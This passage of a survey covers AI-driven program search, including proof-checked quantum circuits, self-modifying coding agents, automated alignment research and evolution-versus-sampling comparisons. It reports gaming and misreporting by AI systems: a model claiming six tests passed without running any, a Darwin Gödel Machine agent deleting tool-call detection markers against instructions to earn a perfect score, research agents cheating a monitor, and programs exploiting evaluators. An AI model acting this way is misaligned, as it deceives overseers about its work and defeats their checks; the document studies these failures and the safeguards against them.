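*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, removes the restriction to checkable circuits by requiring a proof. It describes a Lean library for specifying what a quantum program should do and what resources it may use. For each task, researchers write a specification with blanks. AI agents must fill in the circuit, the number of extra qubits it needs, its resource use, and proofs that its function and resource use are as stated.

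The proofs use a form of Hoare logic, which describes a program by a condition that holds before it runs and another that must hold afterwards. For example, if $x$ is 3 before a program adds 1 to it, then $x$ is 4 afterwards. A quantum state can satisfy a condition partially, to a degree between 0 and 1. A program $P$ is correct for a precondition $\Theta$ and a postcondition $\Psi$ if, for every starting state $\Delta$,

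$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\models\Theta]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[P(\Delta)\models\Psi],$$

where each side is the expected degree to which the state satisfies the condition. If the starting state satisfies $\Theta$ completely, the left side is 1, so the program must finish in a state that satisfies $\Psi$ completely. The proof establishes this by reasoning about the program's steps, without simulating it on every state.

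Each researcher launched a team of Gemini 4 agents, which ranged from a single agent to a hierarchy with specialists in circuit design, error analysis and Lean. The agents, rather than a fixed evolutionary loop, decided what to try, and they could run simulations or numerical optimizers. Teams shared their best verified circuits, partial proofs and dead ends on a wiki, where a new circuit normally had to score at least 5 percent better than the old one to replace it. Every four hours, the teams met in an online forum to criticise each other's unproven ideas. The search still involved proposing, scoring and selecting, as in the older systems, but the agents controlled much more of the process.

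In a simulation of a light-sensitive molecule, the record passed between teams eight times. The largest single saving, 34 percent, began as one team's forum proposal, which another team refined and proved. Across the three scientific simulations, an average of 61 percent of the improvement came from ideas within a team, 24 percent from the forum and 15 percent from the wiki. Shirobokov and colleagues measured these shares after both the forum and the wiki became active, and they acknowledge that credit is often hard to separate. The shares don't measure how well a single team would have done with the same computing budget.

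Agents could edit the files in their workspace, so they could have weakened a theorem or added a convenient axiom. A separate verifier therefore replayed every submission against a frozen copy of the specification. It checked that the theorems and definitions were unchanged, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that the proven cost matched the claimed one.

The table gives the results for the four tasks using the same resource measure, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, with each Toffoli gate counted as four T gates. T gates require a lot of resources on error-corrected machines. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the new qubit count for the enzyme.

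| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times | 100 in the new circuit |
| Fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times | 5,650 to 4,338 |
| Light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times | – |
| Drug-metabolising enzyme | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times | 481 to 333 |

Most of the 290-fold reduction in T gates for arcsine, a routine for loading numbers into a quantum state, did not depend on proof. The agents first searched among circuits that an ordinary computer can test in seconds, and found one with 4,152 T gates on 100 qubits. The best published design, from 2018, uses about 260 times as many T gates. The agents then used gates that are hard to check outside Lean and reduced the count to 3,698, a further 11 percent.

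The fusion circuit is a better example of what proof made possible, because nobody could have tested it. It simulates how hydrogen fuel slows a fast helium nucleus, which helps determine whether the fuel ignites. The model contains 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. The circuit advances the simulation in small steps, and the number of steps grows with the greatest interaction strength it must allow for. The earlier design allowed for every arrangement the qubits could represent, including physically impossible ones. The new circuit converts the electrons' momenta into positions on a grid, where the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at each point, so it can limit the strength it assigns to more crowded arrangements. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step needs 1.42 times as many T gates. Including the reduction in qubits, the overall saving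 is a factor of 11.8.

### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof guarantees that a circuit computes the right function on every input the specification covers. GPT-5.5's ReLU shortcut would have failed this check because it cannot be proved correct for negative numbers. The circuit's cost also comes from a theorem, so the verifier has no timer for a candidate to replace and no leftover answers in memory for it to reuse.

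The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order but does not require the list to contain the original items. A program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and Lean would accept a proof of that. The load balancer that ignored most of the experts benefited from a similar gap in its evaluator. In the quantum project, some candidates scored better without being better circuits because of how a specification counted Toffoli gates. The proofs were valid, so people and agents had to notice the loophole and revise the specification.

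A specification can also rule out good solutions. The fusion task required correct results only for electron states that obey the exclusion principle, so the new circuit could exploit that principle. The task for the light-sensitive molecule required correct results for every state, even unphysical ones, to match the earlier design, so a circuit that relied on the principle in this way would have failed. A proof also doesn't establish that the equations in the specification describe real fuel or a real enzyme well enough, which physicists and chemists still have to judge.

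The measure used to compare circuits leaves out many gates and the physical layout of the qubits, both of which matter on a real machine. Early machines will probably be shorter of qubits than of gates, and some designs could run many T gates at once, so the circuit that scores best on this measure may not be the best one to build. The three scientific circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their predecessors, so they are improvements however the two are weighted. They are still far too large for the first error-corrected machines, which should manage about a million operations. One run of the fusion circuit needs roughly 100 billion T gates.

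## Search loops that build AI agents and training code

A circuit for simulating fusion fuel does only one job. Other searches produce AI agents or the code that trains language models, which have much broader uses than the search objective measures. An evaluator may score an agent only on the tasks in one programming benchmark, but people can then give that agent any programming task, including improving its own code.

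### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which supplies prompts, tools for running commands and editing files, and a procedure for working through a task. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) search over that software while keeping the language model fixed. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove this for realistic changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests them on a coding benchmark instead.

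An earlier system, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), also searched for better agents, but a fixed "meta-agent" wrote all of them. In the DGM, each agent writes its own successors. The search starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
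3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator tests the child on 10 tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent with score $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) and $n$ working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

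For example, an agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This matters because a change that lowers the score can still be a good basis for later changes. The best agent's lineage included two such drops.

The search used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains tasks from existing Python projects, and Polyglot contains smaller tasks in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. That was about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, the share rose from 14 to 38 percent. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, it rose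 from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. There was no similar check on the SWE-bench result, because the tasks used to measure it also helped to select the agent.

Many of the changes were ordinary software engineering. One agent gained a tool that replaces a given piece of text in a file unless the text appears more than once, and many later agents built on it. Others began to attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests, so the search could have produced hard-coded answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found none.

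### Ablations and transfer

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the search made almost no progress. Self-modification mattered less, since the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points when the original agent made every change, as in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, compared with 30 for the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the gap on that benchmark is probably not due to chance. However, a full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed modifier cost about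 $10,000, so the two versions had the same number of iterations but different budgets.

The team then tested the best agents from each search with other language models and on the other search's benchmark. They had scored agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench search and o3-mini in the Polyglot search.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
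| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to other models. Zhang and colleagues describe the Polyglot agent as transferring too, but it gained only about one point with either Claude model. Many of the changes it evolved may have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, the model used in that search. The changes did carry over between programming languages. An agent evolved mostly on Python tasks did about as well on other languages as one evolved on all of them.

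### A perfect score without a repair

The objective of a further experiment was to fix a fault in the agents. The language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text when its input was very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's software wrote special markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The evaluator then found nothing to penalise, although the model could still invent tool calls.

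Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the self-modifying agents because exploits were more frequent when agents could see it. But the detector relied on markers written by code that the agents could edit, so they could still defeat it. Another agent in the same run scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by removing imaginary tool calls from the text. A search that returned only the top scorer would have returned the agent that cheated.

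### Faster training code

Like agents, training code may have broad uses, because code that trains one language model quickly may also help to train others. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 27.

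In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) started from the leading program of August 2025, which took 175.2 seconds. They used a modified version of OpenEvolve to generate about 900 programs, and the best took 172.68 seconds. The main change was to store some of the large weight matrices in a 16-bit format while keeping other numbers at 32 bits. The saving was small, at 2.5 seconds or 1.4 percent, but it was larger than the 1.5 seconds saved by the previous human record.

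The language model could rewrite any part of the program, including the loss calculation. A program could have skipped training by using a loss function that always returned 3.28, or made validation easier by choosing its own text. When a program runs, the environment therefore inserts its own loss function, training and validation data, and fixed validation sequence length. It also blocks changes to the masks that control which tokens the model being trained can use. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the loss function rules out real improvements to it, but they consider this necessary because they had no reliable way to tell an equivalent function from a trivial one.

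According to METR (2026), the contest record had fallen to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, half the time of the evolved program. The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents working with people. METR rates the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, but says that recent human ideas were not very different. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. The history omits failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much computation or human guidance the four records took.

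The Muon optimizer, a human contribution to the contest, has been used in much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cautions that other techniques from the contest may help only at small scale.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published a simpler loop called autoresearch. A coding agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for a fixed time, and checks whether the score has improved. The agent cannot change the data preparation or the evaluation (techntrek, 2026). The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text. Unlike loss per token, it stays comparable if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

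Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two of the problems the agent found, a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism and a lack of regularisation on some of the embeddings. Both look like oversights in the original code, which are useful to fix but easier to find than a new training method. Apidog reports that later changes brought the time down to 1.65 hours.

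Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automating the design of machine-learning systems. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. He is right that its search space is far more open, but the 11 percent gain does not show how much better the agent is than a simpler search with the same budget.

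Kahn also points out that the agent was adjusting the training of a much smaller model, not improving itself. The smaller model could not have replaced the agent.

### Alignment research with a metric

Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can improve any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar loop to ten safety failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

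For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents read earlier research, shared their results on a forum, and worked for up to 48 hours. They could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

If the untrained model scores $b$ on a benchmark and the trained one scores $s$, the method has closed a fraction

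$$c=\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another, the ordinary average is 45 percent but the geometric mean is only 28 percent. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so specialising in an easy benchmark does not pay.

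For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate experiment, agents that optimized only one benchmark did not find a method that generalized.

The methods that improved safety may also have reduced general ability. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability, but it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases.

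Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated method closed 85 percent of the gap and the human idea closed 20 percent. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how the same researchers would have done with their own experiments. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

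A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these methods was included in the reported results, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Alignment research without a metric

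Many questions in alignment research have no such score. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

These results are compatible with the success of Chen and colleagues' agents. A search can use a proposer with poor judgement if it tries many ideas and the evaluator identifies the good ones. Without an evaluator, the proposer or a human reader has to identify them.

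Human readers can also struggle to understand the output of these loops. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes research runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often formed wrong impressions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

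### When the product becomes the proposer

FunSearch relies on the same language model however good its packing rules become, because a packing rule cannot write a better one. The DGM produces agents that can write code, so a better agent may also be better at proposing new agents. Each round could then make the next more productive. Faults can also accumulate, because an agent's descendants inherit its code.

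A rising benchmark score is not enough to show that improvements compound, since more attempts by an equally good proposer can also raise it. A flattening score doesn't rule out compounding, because no agent can score above 100 percent. A better test is to compare an improved proposer with the original, giving each the same number of attempts.

In the DGM's ablation, the original agent made every change. Gains tapered off early, and only 32.5 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. But coding is a favourable case for self-improvement because the benchmark and self-modification require the same skill. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at rewriting itself.

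The DGM also has a fixed, human-written procedure for deciding what to improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part performs the task and another rewrites the whole program, including itself. Its gains on coding were close to the DGM's. It also learned to design rewards for training a simulated robot and to predict which papers conferences had accepted, with 71 percent accuracy on unseen papers.

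*Hyperagents* then moved the evolved programs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With its rewriting part frozen, an evolved program raised grading accuracy from 0 to 63 percent in 50 iterations, while the original program usually made no progress. Transferring only the rewriting part worked almost as well, so the useful skill was in that part. It had acquired code for tracking scores and a memory of what had worked before, both useful for many tasks. The starting accuracy of zero somewhat exaggerates the gain, because the original program didn't give its answers in the required format.

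Experience from the earlier tasks made early progress faster, but there is little evidence that it raised the final level. In a longer test, both the evolved and the original programs could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations. The evolved ones reached 64 percent and the original ones 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Hyperagents* concludes that its experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

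Other successors change different parts of the loop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring whole lineages, and Live-SWE-Agent modifies its own tools while working on a task.

All these systems leave the language model's weights unchanged, which limits how far the proposer can improve. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a model trained on the results of running machine-learning programs to write, improve, debug and combine such programs. In the same search loop, it raised the average medal rate on a set of machine-learning competitions from 39 to 61 percent. On a separate set of research tasks, the share of results that matched the state of the art rose from 50 to 70 percent. Training on the products of search can therefore make a better proposer. To show that these gains compound, the improved model would also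 have to produce a still better successor, with gains that hold up over several rounds.

A proposer can also help train a model stronger than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The search had optimized for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence than a held-out test score.

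The speed of such loops depends heavily on the evaluator. AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training take months to feed back, whereas the small models in Chen and colleagues' main experiments took half an hour to train. More capable models may fail in ways that appear only during days of autonomous work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

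## How much of the result comes from search and how much from the model

A better proposer or more rounds of selection can raise a search's final score, so the score alone does not show how much each contributed. Separating their contributions requires a unit that applies to both, or experiments that hold one fixed.

### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed such a unit. Optimization power is how improbable a result would be without selection. If $A$ is the set of candidates at least as good as the one found, and $P_0(A)$ is the chance that a single random draw belongs to $A$, then

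$$\text{optimization power}=-\log_2 P_0(A)\ \text{bits}.$$

A result that one random draw in 1,024 would equal has 10 bits, and each further bit halves the chance.

Keeping the best of $N$ independent draws makes a result in $A$ at most $N$ times as likely as it is with one draw, so the selection adds at most about $\log_2 N$ bits. This limit is about 10 bits for 1,000 draws and about 20 for a million.

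Selection in rounds can require far fewer candidates than independent sampling. Keeping the best of 10 candidates supplies up to $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits of information. If every round starts from the last winner and gains as much again, 100 rounds supply up to 332 bits using 1,000 candidates. Independent sampling would need about $10^{100}$ candidates to do as well.

If a lock has 100 dials of ten digits each and a display that shows how many dials are right, a search can open it within 1,000 tries by testing all ten digits on each dial in turn and keeping the best. This yields 332 bits, enough to pick out one of 10^100 combinations. If the display shows only whether the lock is open, the search cannot tell which digits are right, and 1,000 tries again yield only 10 bits. Iteration therefore looks decisive in theory, but a search gets near the 332-bit ceiling only if the score reflects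 partial progress and another improvement is always within reach.

### The choice of baseline

The number of bits depends on the baseline distribution $P_0$, which somebody has to choose. In the AutoML-Zero experiments, about one random program in ten million did as well as standard linear regression, or about 23 bits. A current language model writes linear regression whenever asked, so the same program has almost no bits relative to that model's output. Yudkowsky makes a similar point that people give little credit to a solution they find obvious, however hard it would be for a chimpanzee.

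The dependence on a baseline can be put to use. Let $P_M$ be the distribution of programs that a language model writes in response to a fixed prompt. Then

$$-\log_2 P_0(A)=\log_2\frac{P_M(A)}{P_0(A)}-\log_2 P_M(A).$$

The first term on the right is the model's contribution, and the second is what remains for selection. Suppose random typing would produce a good enough packing rule once in $2^{500}$ attempts, and the model produces one in every eight. The model then supplies 497 bits and selection supplies 3. The 497 is fairly arbitrary because, unlike the 3, it would change with the programming language or the permitted length. Anyone can estimate the 3 by drawing independent samples from the model and counting the good ones.

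Bits also measure rank, not the size of an improvement. The best of 214 random networks in the architecture-search study scored nearly 8 bits but was only half a percentage point better than average. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure also ignores the number of trials. Comparisons at equal budgets address that objection.

### Evolution against independent sampling

The most direct comparison is in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., October 2026), which analysed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each system had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks, with GPT-5 mini proposing the programs. The baseline was 8,000 programs per task, which the same model wrote independently from the task description alone.

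Most earlier studies gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the archive, so it is long and grows during the run. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Oved and colleagues therefore gave both methods the same number of tokens, between 28 and 48 million depending on the task, so sampling got about six times as many attempts as evolution. They repeated parts of the comparison with two other models. The table shows evolution's lead over sampling and its range across the three systems.

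| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | – |
| Moving data between clouds | −1 to 5% | – | 53 to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2 to 4% | – | 15 to 25% |
| Language-model serving | 0% | – | 6 to 15% |

(The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a small triangle. Circle packing here means fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii.)

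With GPT-5 mini, evolution led independent sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. Oved and colleagues conclude that independent sampling can often match evolution with a fraction of the tokens. On three of the five tasks, the last doubling of the sampling budget raised the score by less than half a percent, so sampling with half the tokens would have done almost as well. A small gain is expected, since doubling the number of independent samples adds one bit.

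Evolution's average lead was 7 percent with equal tokens, compared with 9 percent with equal numbers of programs. Excluding programs that exploited the scoring had a much larger effect. AdaEvolve's best transaction scheduler had scored five times as high as the sampling baseline by scheduling only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the lead fell to 2 percent.

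The comparison may also understate evolution. Because of the token limit, it used only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs, whose scores were still rising. A lead of 4 percent is also large for this circle-packing problem, since AlphaEvolve's record, which Novikov and colleagues give as 2.6358 against an earlier 2.6340, was an improvement of less than 0.1 percent.

### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve against simpler loops

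Alternatives to a full evolutionary system include independent sampling and a loop that revises one program at a time, without islands or an archive. OpenEvolve has both islands and an archive, and its prompts include other programs as inspiration. ShinkaEvolve, which was designed to need fewer samples, also puts several earlier programs in each prompt, and it rejects proposals that are too similar to old ones.

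*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han et al., 2026) gave several methods 600,000 tokens per problem, or about four dollars' worth of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 40 problems were optimization tasks with no known exact answer, taken from programming contests. Each method had five public test cases to work with, and hidden cases determined the score.

| Method | How it spends the tokens | Programs tested | Score |
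|---|---|---|---|
| Best of N | independent programs, never revised | 96 | 1426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | edits, with archived programs in the prompt | 27 | 1402 |
| Single chain | revises one line of programs throughout | 36 | 1458 |
| Independent refinement | starts afresh after every six programs | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | short attempts, most starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1542 |

OpenEvolve, run in a separate batch, scored about 200 points below the last two methods. Inspiration programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, but this token use does not fully explain its lower score. With twice the tokens, ShinkaEvolve tested more programs than FlashEvolve and still scored 108 points lower.

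Revision clearly helped in this experiment, but a handful of rounds was enough. FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' method, carries its best program forward, yet it did no better than restarting from scratch every six programs. The benefit was far smaller than that of a hundred rounds that each add 3.32 bits. The result is less certain elsewhere, since FlashEvolve's lead over best of N was not statistically clear on two other sets of problems or with either of two other models. Xu and colleagues also wrote their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve.

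Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million programs. Their baseline always edits the best program so far. They added OpenEvolve's components to it one at a time and gave every version the same number of programs, so longer prompts did not count against them. The complete OpenEvolve versions still ranked last, with an estimated 3 percent chance of beating the baseline on most of the 12 combinations. No procedure was reliably better than the baseline overall. Starting many different procedures and dropping the weak ones partway through did help, raising the average score from 84.35 to 85.75 percent.

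ShinkaEvolve did somewhat better in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which used nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A second baseline, which puts a random selection of earlier working programs into the prompt, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance.

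That second baseline never selects programs by score, and its results seem to conflict with those of *DeltaEvolve* (2026). *DeltaEvolve* found that performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen earlier programs instead of the best ones, even with their scores shown. The results may differ because Gideoni and colleagues drew only on programs that had run successfully in the previous generation.

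### Where iteration wins

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had a small open model write 512 edits of the best program so far, kept the best one, and repeated. On circle packing, this passed the best published result in 14 rounds and under five hours, though by less than a hundred-millionth. Choosing the best of 512 programs in each of 14 rounds can supply at most 126 bits of information, while choosing once from the same total of 7,168 programs, drawn independently, can supply only about 13. Independent sampling with as many programs did worse on circle packing but about equally well on a problem about sums and differences of sets.

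Several other tests favour evolution, though they gave each method the same number of programs or evaluations, not the same number of tokens. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), only the full evolutionary system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved control programs for mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run. Results kept improving with evolution, while prompting alone gained little after the first few samples.

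AlphaEvolve's own ablations, in which removing evolution hurt on both tasks, fit this pattern once the conditions are compared.

- The tasks were matrix decompositions and kissing numbers, where a good solution can be improved many times. Oved and colleagues give the same explanation for the Heilbronn problem. The kissing number was also the clearest failure of cheap search in the study by Gideoni and colleagues, where every method stopped at 438 spheres or fewer, against AlphaEvolve's 593.
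- The models were older. A stronger model may write a near-optimal program at the first attempt, which leaves less for selection to do. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the task.
- The budget was a share of total computing, which is closer to tokens than to a count of programs. The unit is therefore unlikely to explain much of AlphaEvolve's result.
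- The baseline could not build on its earlier successes, but even a loop with no archive can.

FunSearch's ablation compared runs with and without evolution at the same number of programs. No run without evolution found the complete admissible set in roughly two million programs. The set was therefore probably rarer than one in a few million among the model's answers to the starting prompt, a rarity of more than about 21 bits. Independent sampling is a poor way to find results that rare.

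Even on tasks where iteration helps, more iterations can be wasteful. *Evolution or Illusion?*, by the same team (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), tested different ways to divide a fixed number of proposals between more runs and longer runs. AdaEvolve did best on transaction scheduling with 40 iterations per run, and EvoX did best on language-model serving with 60, out of a possible 200. The number of runs also affected how the systems ranked. For moving data between clouds, EvoX came last with a single run and first with the best of 40, so comparing systems on one run each can easily give the wrong winner.

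### What is general in each generation

Thompson evolved a hardware circuit by flipping bits at random and selecting among the results. Because the flips were random, all the information that distinguished the final circuit from a random one had to come from selection. This was at most 1,800 bits, the length of the circuit's configuration string. The selection procedure was general enough to work for oscillators and antennas too, although each needed a new way of encoding candidates and a new evaluator.

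Random baselines showed that much of what carried over between tasks in architecture search came from the search spaces people had designed. Those spaces contained only neural networks, though, so they could not be used for problems such as bin packing.

Recent systems are general mainly because of the language model, which can propose packing rules, matrix algorithms and GPU kernels without anyone writing a new list of mutations for each. The surrounding search loop matters less, and researchers can often simplify it without getting worse results. *The Little Scientist* (2026), for example, made its agent state a hypothesis and compare it with the outcome, then found that this structure gave no improvement over a minimal loop.

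Having the model do more work on each program can improve results more than running more rounds of search. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, agents that tested and debugged each program produced fewer candidates than OpenEvolve from the same 40 million tokens, but reached higher scores on circle packing. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that a model's general ability is distinct from its skill at improving programs within a search, so a more capable model is not necessarily better at proposing candidates.

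People still choose how to formulate the problem, and that choice can matter more than the model or the search loop. On one inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested reached the same figure. They then rewrote the problem by hand to cover a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, all three methods, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

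## Whether these systems count as narrow

Georgiev and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve, call it a "generic evolutionary coding agent" but warn in the same paper that it is "not a general-purpose solver". Both descriptions are fair because they apply to different things. Much of the disagreement comes from using the same word for the objective, the engine and its output. This matters most when people cite narrowness as a reason to trust a system, because their argument holds only if the relevant part is narrow.

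### The case for "narrow"

The argument that these systems are narrow has three premises:

1. The evaluator fixes what the system pursues.
2. The evaluator concerns one task.
3. Each run has a fixed budget and then ends.

If all three hold, a run should do little besides its task, however capable the proposer is. For example, a search for a packing rule should return a rule and then stop.

The premise about what the evaluator fixes is true of selection, which depends only on the evaluator's scores. Layzell wanted an oscillator, so the evaluator rewarded amplitude and a steady frequency near 25 kHz. The search improved those scores but sometimes produced a radio instead. The evaluator fixes which scores count as good, but a candidate can earn a good score without doing the task, so the premise doesn't guarantee that the system will do what was intended.

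A score also leaves much of a program's behavior unconstrained. Suppose two packing programs place every item identically, but one of them also copies the delivery list to another computer. They get the same score, so selection doesn't favor either, and the copying survives or disappears by chance. Selection would remove it only if it used something the evaluator penalizes, such as time. A language model used as the proposer also has tendencies that come from its own training, not from the evaluator.

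The logic puzzle is a good test of the premise about one task. Its objective is very narrow, since the player only has to pick one of three doors, yet the winning program relied on knowledge of how language models react to a fake system override. A narrow objective limits what counts as success but does little to restrict how a program achieves it.

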